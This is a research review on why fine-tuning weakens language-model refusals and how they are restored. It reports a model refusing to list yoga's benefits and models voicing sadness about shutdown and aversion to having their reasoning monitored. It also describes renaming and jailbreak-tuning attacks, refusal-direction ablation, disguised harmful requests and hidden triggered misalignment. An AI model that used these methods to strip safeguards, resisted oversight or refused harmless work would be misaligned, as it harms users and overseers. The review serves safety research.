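Unlike role-play data, which supplies a particular character, *What am I, if not an AI?*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, took away the old self-description without supplying a new one. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 200 questions about identity, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its own answers over others. Most of the reward was for not sounding like an AI, and the rest was for engaging, coherent answers.

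Both models invented human identities for themselves. Mistral usually claimed to be a Catholic American woman, often called Maria, while Llama claimed to be various rural, working-class Americans, including a park ranger called Emily. Both denied being artificial when asked directly, but when a question ruled out being human, Mistral claimed to be a house cat. The training may have taught the models to avoid saying they were AI more than it taught them to maintain a single human identity.

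The follow-up test used 40 political and social questions and no harmful requests, so it didn't measure whether refusals changed. It did show a change in a related behavior. The original models avoided direct answers to political questions, while the trained models answered directly and shifted toward progressive positions on most topics. This change could come from the new personas or from the reward for engaging answers. The author reports that the models settled into flat denials and evasions before that reward was added.

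This was a small, informal study of two small models, with one automatic judge and three sampled answers to each question. Still, unlike the model in the renaming experiment, these models have a new identity with no vow of obedience, so running HEx-PHI on them would be an easy and useful test.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) studies a similar change in self-description. Models fine-tuned on claims of consciousness expressed sadness about shutdown and an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, although the training text mentioned neither. They stayed cooperative on practical tasks. The effects were larger in GPT-4.1 than in two open models. So changing what a model claims to be can also change other preferences it states, as the character explanation predicts, without making the model generally hostile.

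### Teaching refusals with and without an identity

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, by contrast, added refusals to the training data. All versions of the data expressed the same safety rules, and each had 130 examples, 100 of them refusals. In one, the assistant refused because it followed the commandments of an invented faith. Another kept similar commitments but removed the faith and all explicit talk of identity.

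Zhang tested three small models on HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful or otherwise prohibited requests. The average refusal rate rose from 56.0 percent to 62.7 percent with the creed and to 75.1 percent with the version without identity. When Zhang replaced 20 ordinary examples in the creed data with examples of the model reflecting on its own nature, the rate was 60.4 percent. A new identity evidently doesn't have to weaken refusals if the new character refuses, but describing refusal as part of that identity didn't strengthen it more than leaving identity out.

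The version without identity language was also shorter and more direct, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of identity language. For plain harmful requests, that version's advantage over the creed was only 1 to 8 points. Most of the gap came from copyright requests and requests that depend on added context. An invented religion may also fit badly with the assistant character the models had already learned. And a model can act in character without describing that character, so the result mainly counts against the narrower idea that refusals last better when the model presents them as part of its identity.

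### Testing under a different prompt

If fine-tuning weakens refusals only under the training prompt, the model still behaves as the original assistant under other prompts and may be adopting a different role under the training prompt. If refusals weaken under every prompt, fine-tuning has changed either the default assistant or the mechanism that produces its refusals.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on GSM8K word problems under one prompt and tested it under several. The table covers a plain format, the Alpaca format that Qi and colleagues used, and a format with Meta's recommended safety prompt, which tells the model to be helpful but safe. Each figure is the share of answers that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests from categories in which fine-tuned models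 tend to fail. Results after training are averages over three runs.

| Prompt in training | Tested with plain prompt | Tested with Alpaca prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Plain | 11.0% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Alpaca | 8.1% | 46.4% | 1.0% |
| Safety | 6.8% | 18.9% | 18.1% |

Each test prompt gave its worst result when training had used the same prompt. But with the plain and Alpaca prompts, the rate also rose after training under a different one. For a given test prompt, we can express the part of the loss that carries over as

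$$c = \frac{r_{\text{other}} - r_{\text{before}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{before}}$ is the rate before fine-tuning, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the rate after training under the test prompt, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the average rate after training under the other two prompts. A value of 0 means that training under the other prompts leaves the average rate unchanged, and a value of 1 means that it changes the rate as much as training under the test prompt does. From the table, $c$ is about 0.57 for the plain prompt, 0.36 for the Alpaca prompt and 0.06 for the safety prompt.

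The last figure could be low only because the model was obeying a prompt that asked for safe behavior. The results under the two neutral prompts are better evidence, and they show that much of the damage had become part of the model's general behavior.

The results were even less consistent when Lyu, Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama-2 once under each prompt on OpenOrca, a broader set of instructions. When tested with the Alpaca prompt, the three models gave fully harmful answers 42.5, 44.8 and 45.8 percent of the time, so the training prompt made almost no difference. When tested with the plain prompt, the model trained under the Alpaca prompt gave such answers only 5.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for the model trained under the plain prompt. The same training can therefore look like a general loss of refusals or hardly any loss, depending on the test prompt.

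GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the word problems, came closer to the pattern of a separate role. With the Alpaca and safety prompts, only about a seventh of the loss carried over from other training prompts. The plain prompt had no loss to carry over, because training under it lowered the rate from 27.3 to 22.8 percent.

Llama-2's improvement in mathematics carried over to the safety prompt much more than its loss of refusals did. Under the safety prompt, its accuracy on word problems was 6.5 percent before training, 33.5 percent after training with that prompt and 30.0 percent after training with the plain one. By the same formula, 87 percent of the improvement carried over, so changing the prompt didn't simply switch off the fine-tuning. The character explanation can account for this if the skill belongs to the network and the willingness to help with harm belongs to a role. But a refusal mechanism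 that responds strongly to the safety prompt would produce the same result.

Training with one prompt also does some damage to safety under similar prompts. After training with a different safety prompt that reminds the model about safety before and after the user's message, the rate under Meta's safety prompt was 10.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent after training with the plain prompt.

The user's request can also be a cue. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for something harmful. Under the plain prompt, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 4 percent of these before fine-tuning and 22 percent afterwards. Adding 2,483 harmful requests with safe answers to the training data nearly eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but reduced the rate for the disguised requests only to 14 percent. A model can therefore do well on a standard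 safety test and still give harmful answers when a request resembles its task data.

### Roles and triggers

A loss of safety behavior that depends on the training prompt does not necessarily involve a role. The model may only have tied the behavior to a fixed piece of text. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes this effect. In that study, rephrasing the training prompts made traits less dependent on them.

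In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that fine-tuning can create "conditional personas", which appear only with cues from the training data. One of their findings complicates the best-known support for the persona selection model, which is that training on insecure code seemed to cause no broad misbehavior when users had requested the code for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 percent when the prompts also mentioned preparing a class, much like the training requests. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

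In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless answers that match Hitler's biography, such as his favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example had a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested, the models gave Hitler's name as their own nearly every time with the training prompt but almost never with no system prompt, apart from one failed run that the team excluded. The Hitler identity therefore looks very much like a role that the context triggers.

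But some models also took on the name when the prompt told them never to adopt an unexpected character, or when it shared only a few words with the original, so the models weren't following the prompt's meaning. Self-identification as the character rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 percent, while misaligned answers to other questions rose only from 6 to 13 percent.

### The model's own name as a trigger

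The cue can even be the name the model has always had. In an informal 2026 experiment, one person fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 conversations that were supposed to show a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The software automatically added the model's default system prompt to every example. It begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", followed by an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

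The tests kept the instruction to be helpful and either included or removed the identity sentence. GPT-4o judged the answers to 26 questions, 18 of which the experimenter had written. The table leaves out incoherent answers and gives each question equal weight.

| Model | Misaligned answers with the identity sentence | Misaligned answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned, first run | 5.0% | 2.1% |
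| Fine-tuned, second run | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuned, third run | 5.4% | 1.7% |

The 1 to 2 percent that remained without the identity sentence suggests some change in the default assistant. Adding the sentence raised the rate further, so stating the model's original identity didn't restore its original behavior. If the sentence evokes a persona, fine-tuning has altered that persona. The whole prompt didn't have to match for the rate to rise. In an earlier run with 20 of the questions, adding the identity sentence to two medical prompts raised the rate from 0 to 3.7 percent for one and from 2.0 to 4.3 percent for the other.

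These figures are small, and they measure bad advice, not refusals. In the first run, the sentence also made more answers incoherent, and counting every answer narrowed the gap to 3.5 versus 1.9 percent. Nearly all of the gap came from the experimenter's own questions about practical matters, such as whether to keep driving on grinding brakes. The eight standard questions, mostly about values and identity, showed almost no gap. The data may not have been entirely benign, since earlier turns in some conversations came from an older dataset that contains some harmful answers.

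Another forum study from 2026, *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*, trained the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on narrow data such as bad medical advice. Leaving the default system prompt out of training greatly reduced the resulting misalignment, even though the prompt was still used in testing. The study measured misalignment by accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but this score partly reflects ability. One commenter doubted that the difference was statistically significant and reported broad misalignment in the same model after training with an empty system prompt.

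A mismatch between the training and test prompts does not fully explain the reduction, since the team replied that removing the prompt from the test as well raised misalignment only a little. The prompt's presence during training may therefore matter in itself, perhaps because Qwen's original post-training used it too. The team suspects that the wording is unimportant and that even gibberish would work if post-training had used it consistently. Neither Qwen study tested another company's name or a meaningless sentence in its place. If either worked equally well, the effect would depend on familiar text and not on the model's identity.

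## Restoring refusals with a few examples

Zheng, Cai and colleagues found in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that fine-tuning on ten refusals can undo most of the effect of the ten renaming examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a single refusal in *Safety at One Shot*. Zheng and colleagues estimate that safety training typically uses over 100,000 examples. A model that had lost what it learned from those examples shouldn't recover it from ten, so the quick repair is evidence against general drift. But the repaired model may have learned a new habit of refusing rather than recovered its old one.

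### Ten refusals from the original model

Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the renaming examples for ten updates. The share of AdvBench requests that it failed to refuse rose from 0 to 99.8 percent. They then took ten harmful requests from another source, had the original model write refusals to them, and trained the renamed model on these request-refusal pairs for another ten updates. The share it failed to refuse fell to 0.77 percent, or about 4 of the 520 requests.

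The repair requests appear in the paper in plain wording, but the test requests addressed the model by its new name. So the refusals carried over to the format in which the model had learned to obey. One of the five printed refusals again contains the phrase "I'm just an AI". The old self-description may have returned, or the model may have copied the phrase from the repair examples, which also contain it.

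### Lost knowledge and lost task alignment

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss spurious forgetting. They distinguish a model's underlying knowledge from its "task alignment", meaning its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. Losing either one can make performance collapse, but only lost task alignment should be easy to restore.

To separate the two, they trained a new model from scratch on statements giving the birthdays, universities and other details of 100,000 invented people. They next taught it to answer questions about these people, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 updates of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

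To test what knowledge remained, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and measured its accuracy on the other half. One invented person's birthday provides no information about another's, so the model could answer the second half only if it still had those facts. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100 percent throughout the first 150 updates and 96 percent at the end. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the drop was measured on only the first token of each answer, while recovery required the whole answer to be right.

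Something similar happened when Zheng and colleagues trained a real model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on eight tasks in turn. Its score for judging the tone of central-bank statements fell from 37 percent to zero after training on science questions, then rose to 62 percent after the next task, arithmetic. Arithmetic can't have retaught the model to judge tone, so the ability must have survived the science training.

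The refusal experiment has no control as good as the held-out facts. Refusing is a general rule, and a model could conceivably learn it from ten examples without having known it before. The obvious control would be to give the same ten refusals to a model with no safety training. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) used a related design, training base models on sets of 1,000 ordinary responses with refusals added, but the fewest it added was 100.

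Two findings suggest that such a model would learn quickly. Base models already continue a refusal that has been started for them, which Qi and colleagues described in 2024 as a shortcut that safety training can exploit. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared chat models with their base models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. In both kinds of model, activations aligned closely with the refusal direction on the harmful instructions and much less on the harmless ones. Safety training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals, and ten examples might reconnect it without relying on anything left over from safety training.

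Zheng and colleagues also found that they could largely prevent the loss by keeping the model's lowest six layers fixed during the renaming training. With only three fixed, 79.6 percent of requests still got past the model, compared with 1.15 percent with six. In several of the printed answers, the six-layer model calls itself an AI assistant or language model even when the user addresses it by the new name. The fixed layers may have kept it from learning the new identity, which would make its refusals unsurprising under the character explanation. But the paper prints only refusals, and the model may have used the new name when it did ordinary tasks.

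### Repair with one example

Zhang and colleagues trained each damaged model for ten passes on a single example, a question about getting around security checks answered with a two-sentence refusal. They had searched 256 candidates for the example that would best restore the original model's answers to harmful requests while changing task performance least. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI. The identity-shifting data in this experiment had 100 examples.

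| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Identity-shifting | 1.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Identity-shifting | 23.6% | 81.8% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Identity-shifting | 12.1% | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SAMSum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | SAMSum | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
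| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SAMSum | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Repair worked about as well after fine-tuning on harmless summaries as after identity shifting, and the models kept what they had learned about summarizing. Training on one refusal about computer security restored refusals across eleven categories, which suggests that benign fine-tuning had not removed many separate pieces of safety behavior.

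Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the example's gradient. About 20 of the thousands of possible directions in each weight matrix account for 86 to 95 percent of the gradient's squared size. These directions overlap heavily with those of the average gradient over all 256 candidates, with scores of 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. On this account, training on one refusal changes the model in nearly the same direction as training on hundreds would.

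I find the first half of this argument unconvincing. For a weight matrix $W$, the gradient from one example with $T$ tokens is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t\, x_t^{\top}$$

where $x_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is how the loss responds to its output there. Each term contributes one direction, so the sum has at most $T$ of them. A short example must therefore have a gradient with few directions, whatever it teaches. The overlap with other refusals is more informative, though some of it may reflect only that refusals open alike.

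The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of updates needed depends on the number of important directions and not on the size of the model. Consistent with this, repair took no more than ten passes for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. But the theorem only covers how fast a model fits the safety example, so it doesn't explain why the model then refuses other requests.

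Other examples worked too, including one in which the user asks to hear something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. After a Llama-3.1 model had been fine-tuned on harmful data, training it on this example alone reduced its attack success rate from 95.5 percent to zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the refusal matters more than its wording, but this reply expresses no objection. The attack success rate would also be zero if the model answered every harmful request by saying it didn't understand.

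### Mixing refusals into the training data

In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues added safety examples during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten safety examples cut the harmfulness rate after identity shifting from 87.3 to 13.0 percent, while 1,000 cut the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca only from 31.8 to 22.1 percent. One possible explanation, though these results don't establish it, is that identity shifting does shallow damage that is easy to prevent and harmless data does deeper damage.

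The sizes of the datasets make that conclusion doubtful. Ten safety examples were half of the identity-shifting mixture, but 1,000 were only about 2 percent of the Alpaca mixture. The models also started from different rates, so it helps to calculate how much of the damage the safety examples prevented:

$$\frac{r_{\text{without}} - r_{\text{with}}}{r_{\text{without}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{before}}$ is the harmfulness rate before fine-tuning, and the other two are the rates after fine-tuning without and with safety examples.

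| Fine-tuning data | Safety examples added | Share of the mixture | Harmfulness rate | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 renaming examples | 3 | 23% | 43.3% | 50% |
| 10 renaming examples | 10 | 50% | 13.0% | 85% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 10 | 9% | 72.1% | 22% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 100 | 50% | 23.0% | 76% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 0.5% | 21.8% | 38% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 2% | 22.1% | 37% |

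The safety examples prevented more damage in Alpaca, relative to their share of the data, than in any other dataset. They made up 0.5 percent of the Alpaca mixture and prevented 38 percent of the damage, whereas they made up 9 percent of the openly harmful mixture and prevented 22 percent.

Dilution doesn't explain everything. Going from 250 to 1,000 safety examples in Alpaca made no difference, and 500 gave 19.7 percent, only eight requests better than 1,000. If the refusals had been too rare, four times as many should have helped. Perhaps the examples taught the model to refuse only the kinds of request they covered, and the remaining harmful answers were to other kinds. A breakdown by category would test this.

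The timing probably matters as well. When refusals are mixed into Alpaca, thousands of ordinary answers keep changing the weights in other ways until training ends. No later training counteracts refusals added afterwards. Timing made the same difference with the invented biographies, where accuracy on the old questions was 81 percent when half of them were mixed into the new training and 96 percent when the model was retrained on half of them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues' success with SAMSum also suggests that damage from harmless data isn't especially hard to repair, although they used different models and a different dataset.

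### Whether a displaced character could return as cheaply

Restoring refusals with a few examples may not be strong evidence for the mechanism explanation, because a changed character may also be easy to reverse. If emergent misalignment is a change of persona, as OpenAI thinks, then 120 examples of secure code were enough to reverse one. OpenAI reports that even data unrelated to the original bad examples can reverse the misalignment.

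The persona selection model and the mechanism explanation both predict that a few examples will be enough to restore refusals. On the persona selection model, if the network can still simulate the old Assistant, training only has to make the Assistant the more likely speaker. A refusal is good evidence that the Assistant is speaking, because a wholly obedient agent would never refuse. On the mechanism explanation, training on the same refusal raises the probability of openings like "I cannot".

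The reversal of emergent misalignment may also be less complete than it looks. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 answers from a helpful and harmless assistant. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when prompted to format their output as Python code. Mixing the two kinds of data led to similar behavior. When 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions and 25.0 percent of the time with the coding prompt. Brief fine-tuning on secure code might likewise hide a bad persona without removing it.

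Repaired refusals seem to last better than repaired personas when the old cues return. Zheng and colleagues' model refused even when the test requests used its new name. Zhang and colleagues repaired models that had learned to give harmful answers when a trigger appeared in the request. With the trigger present, the attack success rate fell from 92.7 percent to zero for Llama-3.1 and to 10.6 percent for Qwen. This doesn't show that refusals are easier to repair than personas, because the repair data differed. Refusal examples directly contradict the behavior they are meant to replace, but helpful chats about other topics don't contradict insecure code.

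The single-example repair could be used to test the character explanation, because the refusal in its example contains nothing about the assistant's identity. If training on that example also made an identity-shifted model stop using its new name during ordinary tasks, that would suggest the name and the refusals are parts of one character. Zhang and colleagues measured harmfulness and task performance, so their results don't show whether this happened.

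### A new habit of refusing

The repaired models in the one-example experiments refused more than the originals. Mistral's attack success rate was 23.6 percent before any fine-tuning and 15.5 percent after identity shifting and repair, a difference of 27 requests. The differences for Llama and Qwen were smaller but in the same direction in every setting in the main results. If the repair had only restored the old behavior, the rate should have returned to its old value. In one printed example, the repaired Llama answers a request about making a bomb with a short refusal that ends in advice to follow safety guidelines, much like the repair example. The original model's refusal was longer and explained the danger.

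The training may therefore have added a new habit, and such habits can spread to harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on refusals learn to associate refusing with harmless features of the requests as well as harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* separates the refusal statement from the reasons given for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Zhang and colleagues' repair example consists almost entirely of such a statement.

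Zheng and colleagues didn't test their repaired model on harmless requests. One of their ten repair examples is a refusal to explain how to evict a tenant legally, apparently because the original model misread the question. Qi and colleagues didn't measure false refusals in their mixing experiments either, and left the trade-off between safety and usefulness to later work.

Zhang and colleagues checked task scores, MMLU and MT-Bench, which hardly changed. Such scores would reveal a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions about medicines or locks. They also tested a variant that edits the weights directly along the main directions of the safety gradient, and found that too strong an edit made the model reject harmless requests and perform worse on tasks.

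Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, measured false refusals directly. Their method uses no further training. It takes the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ from the original chat model and edits the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer's output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\mathbf{r}^{\top}\Pi h)\,\mathbf{r}$$

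where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. The edit amplifies a refusal signal that is already there. In a medical version of Llama-2, that signal had lost only about a quarter of its strength, mostly because earlier layers passed on less of it.

In a version of Gemma-2 fine-tuned on financial data, the edit reduced the attack success rate for direct harmful requests from 21 percent to zero. The other four models started at 0 or 1 percent, so there was little to restore. Across all five, the rate of wrongful refusals on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions changed by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. An older method that adds the refusal direction to every input raised that rate by 89 to 99 points, but a model treated that way would look almost perfectly repaired on a test of only harmful requests.

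Alpaca instructions are an easy test, because few of them sound dangerous. XSTest, which contains harmless questions worded like unsafe ones, would be a harder test for all of these repairs.

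## Removing the refusal direction alone

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so it is hard to tell what a fine-tuned model has lost. Researchers can make a much narrower change by removing a single direction in the model's activations that controls refusal. This is the clearest test of the mechanism explanation, because if fine-tuning only disables refusal, the fine-tuned model should resemble the edited one. Models fine-tuned on openly harmful data mostly do not resemble it. The evidence on identity-shifting and benign fine-tuning is more limited, and it suggests that much of the refusal signal survives but is outweighed by a stronger tendency to comply.

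### Finding and removing the direction

At each layer, a model's activation for a token is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. If activations lie further along a direction whenever the text has a certain property, researchers can use the direction to detect the property or to change how the model responds to it.

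*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, found such a direction by subtracting one average from another. The team ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and token position, they calculated

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

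where each $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation for one set of instructions. From these candidates they chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect. Directional ablation then removes the part of every activation $\mathbf{x}$ that lies along this direction. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1, the new activation is

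$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along this direction, and the harmless average extends 2 units. Removing those 7 units from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Removing 2 units from (2, 1) leaves the same point, so the two averages coincide. A harmful request at (6, 4) ends up at (1.92, −1.44), so some of what distinguished it from other requests survives.

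Editing the weights so that no layer can write along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ has the same effect. This edit is called weight orthogonalization, and people often call the edited models "abliterated".

The example also shows a weakness of ablation. It moved both averages to zero along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, where neither had been before. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the model may not be able to use the new activation, and reports that ablation made one model produce nonsense.

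### What ablation did to chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before ablation and far fewer after it. Adding the direction increased refusals, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly changed general ability in most of the models, but all 13 lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA. That benchmark covers conspiracies and stereotypes, where a careful answer may have something in common with a refusal. When asked why the government lies about alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version speculated about the government's motives, so even this narrow edit affected more than outright refusals.

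The edited model still repeated the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when a user asked it to, so the edit doesn't work by blocking the words of a refusal. The direction seems instead to act before the model chooses its opening words, which agrees with the view that the direction helps determine them.

The system prompt made a large difference for some models. The edited Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 79.9 percent on 159 harmful requests without a system prompt and 22.6 percent with Meta's safety prompt. The rate for the edited Qwen 7B was 79.2 percent with its own short prompt and 75.5 percent with Meta's. Llama-2 therefore seems able to refuse through a mechanism other than the removed direction. Llama-2 models fine-tuned on word problems also gave far fewer harmful answers under a safety prompt.

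### More than one direction

Later work describes refusal as involving several directions. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a "refusal cone", an idea they take from Wollschläger and colleagues. Given $k$ perpendicular directions $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_k$, the cone is

$$C = \left\{ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \mathbf{b}_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0 \right\}$$

Refusal may depend on a cone of directions, which contains every combination of directions such as $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ with non-negative coefficients. If so, removing $\mathbf{b}_1$ could leave a model able to refuse through $\mathbf{b}_2$. According to *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), removing several directions can work better than removing one.

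An abliterated model may therefore keep part of its refusal process, which makes it an imperfect standard for comparison. It is also unclear what the removed direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the refusal direction because of its effect, but acknowledged that it might instead represent harm or danger. Other researchers have since tried to separate these concepts from refusal.

### Side effects of ablation and harmful fine-tuning

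In a first comparison of ablation with fine-tuning, Arditi and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them. The original model refused 95 percent of requests, the ablated model refused 1 percent, and the fine-tuned model refused none. The team also measured how well each model predicted text the original model had written. The loss, which is higher for worse predictions, was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after ablation and 0.273 after fine-tuning. By this measure, fine-tuning changed the model's ordinary writing about four times as much as ablation did.

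Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared three interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewarded the model's own answers for being harmful, and directional ablation. All three produced average harm scores of about 4.6 to 5 out of 5 on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, where the original Qwen scored 1.04 and 1.60. The side effects differed much more, as the table shows (scores in percent, higher is better).

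| Test | Model | Original | Directional ablation | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Qwen | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| | Llama | 84.6 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 0.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Qwen | 68.9 | 69.5 | 66.8 | 24.9 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Qwen | 62.9 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 45.9 |
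| | Llama | 55.0 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Qwen | 77.2 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 44.7 |
| | Llama | 64.1 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 38.0 |

Ablation had little effect on most of these scores, while fine-tuning lowered all of them. Fine-tuning also changed the models' answers to personality questionnaires more than the other methods did. Reinforcement learning did little damage to Qwen but made Llama noticeably worse on truthfulness and bias. Ablation had one large side effect not shown in the table, lowering Qwen's score on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements, from 83.4 to 68.4 percent.

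Fine-tuning did unusually severe damage in this experiment. A Llama model that solves 0.7 percent of word problems has lost far more than its refusals. Training on harmful data doesn't always do this much damage, since GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of its general ability when Qi and colleagues trained it on 100 harmful examples. Kabir and Tiganj's result shows how destructive such training can be, but it is weak evidence of how much damage is necessary to remove refusals.

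*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) found a similar contrast in six models when it compared weight orthogonalization with jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning here meant fine-tuning on a mostly harmless dataset in which 2 percent of the examples combined jailbreak instructions with harmful answers. Jailbreak-tuning reduced refusals more in three of the models, and orthogonalization did in the other three. On a dialogue summarization test, jailbreak-tuning raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41.2 percentage points on average, while orthogonalization lowered it by 1.7 points. General test scores fell by 13.4 percent after jailbreak-tuning and 2.2 percent after orthogonalization.

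Much of that difference may be unrelated to refusals. The harmless 98 percent of the tuning data came from a dataset that trains models to complete book passages, and a model that has learned to continue books may well summarize dialogues badly. Fine-tuning a model on the book passages alone would show how much of the damage they caused.

Orthogonalization was less effective on one of Halloran's reasoning models, a version of Qwen3-4B. The model still refused 70.6 percent of harmful requests, down from 81.2 percent, and its general scores fell more than after jailbreak-tuning. The model may use several refusal directions, or its reasoning may lead it to refuse.

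These comparisons count against the strict claim that harmful fine-tuning only disables refusal. They don't rule out a weaker version of the mechanism explanation, in which training disables refusal narrowly and separately teaches the style of the new data. Testing that version would require a second fine-tuned model that learned the same style from similar data but still refused. Any side effects the two models shared could not explain why only the first stopped refusing.

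### What remains of the refusal signal

Kabir and Tiganj also measured how far apart their models represented harmful and harmless requests along the original refusal direction, a gap of 7 − 2 = 5 units in the two-number example. Ablation nearly eliminated the gap, as expected. Reinforcement learning preserved substantially more of it than fine-tuning did.

They then tried to restore refusals by putting the original direction back. This largely reversed the edit in the abliterated models, worked only partly after reinforcement learning, and had almost no effect after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had therefore lost more than this one signal, though they could also no longer do arithmetic, and models that damaged would be hard to repair by any method. The reinforcement-learning models are more informative, because they complied with nearly everything while keeping much of the signal and,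 in Qwen's case, nearly all of their other abilities. A model can evidently stop refusing with few side effects even when the main change is not to its refusal direction.

The models also responded differently to an instruction to consider safety before answering. After reinforcement learning, this instruction reduced the mean harm score from 4.99 to 1.53 for Qwen and from 4.98 to 2.56 for Llama. After fine-tuning, it hardly changed the scores (4.54 to 4.29 for Qwen and 4.83 to 4.78 for Llama). Abliterated Qwen improved moderately, and abliterated Llama improved more. Since models with the same direction removed can respond differently, a model's response to a safety prompt is weak evidence about whether its refusal mechanism is intact.

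Reinforcement learning on just eight requests from one category of harm, such as deception, made the models comply across 16 categories, with a mean harm score of about 4.6. The main exception was training on privacy requests, which generalized less well. The breadth of this effect suggests that refusals in different categories depend on something shared, which could be a mechanism or a character.

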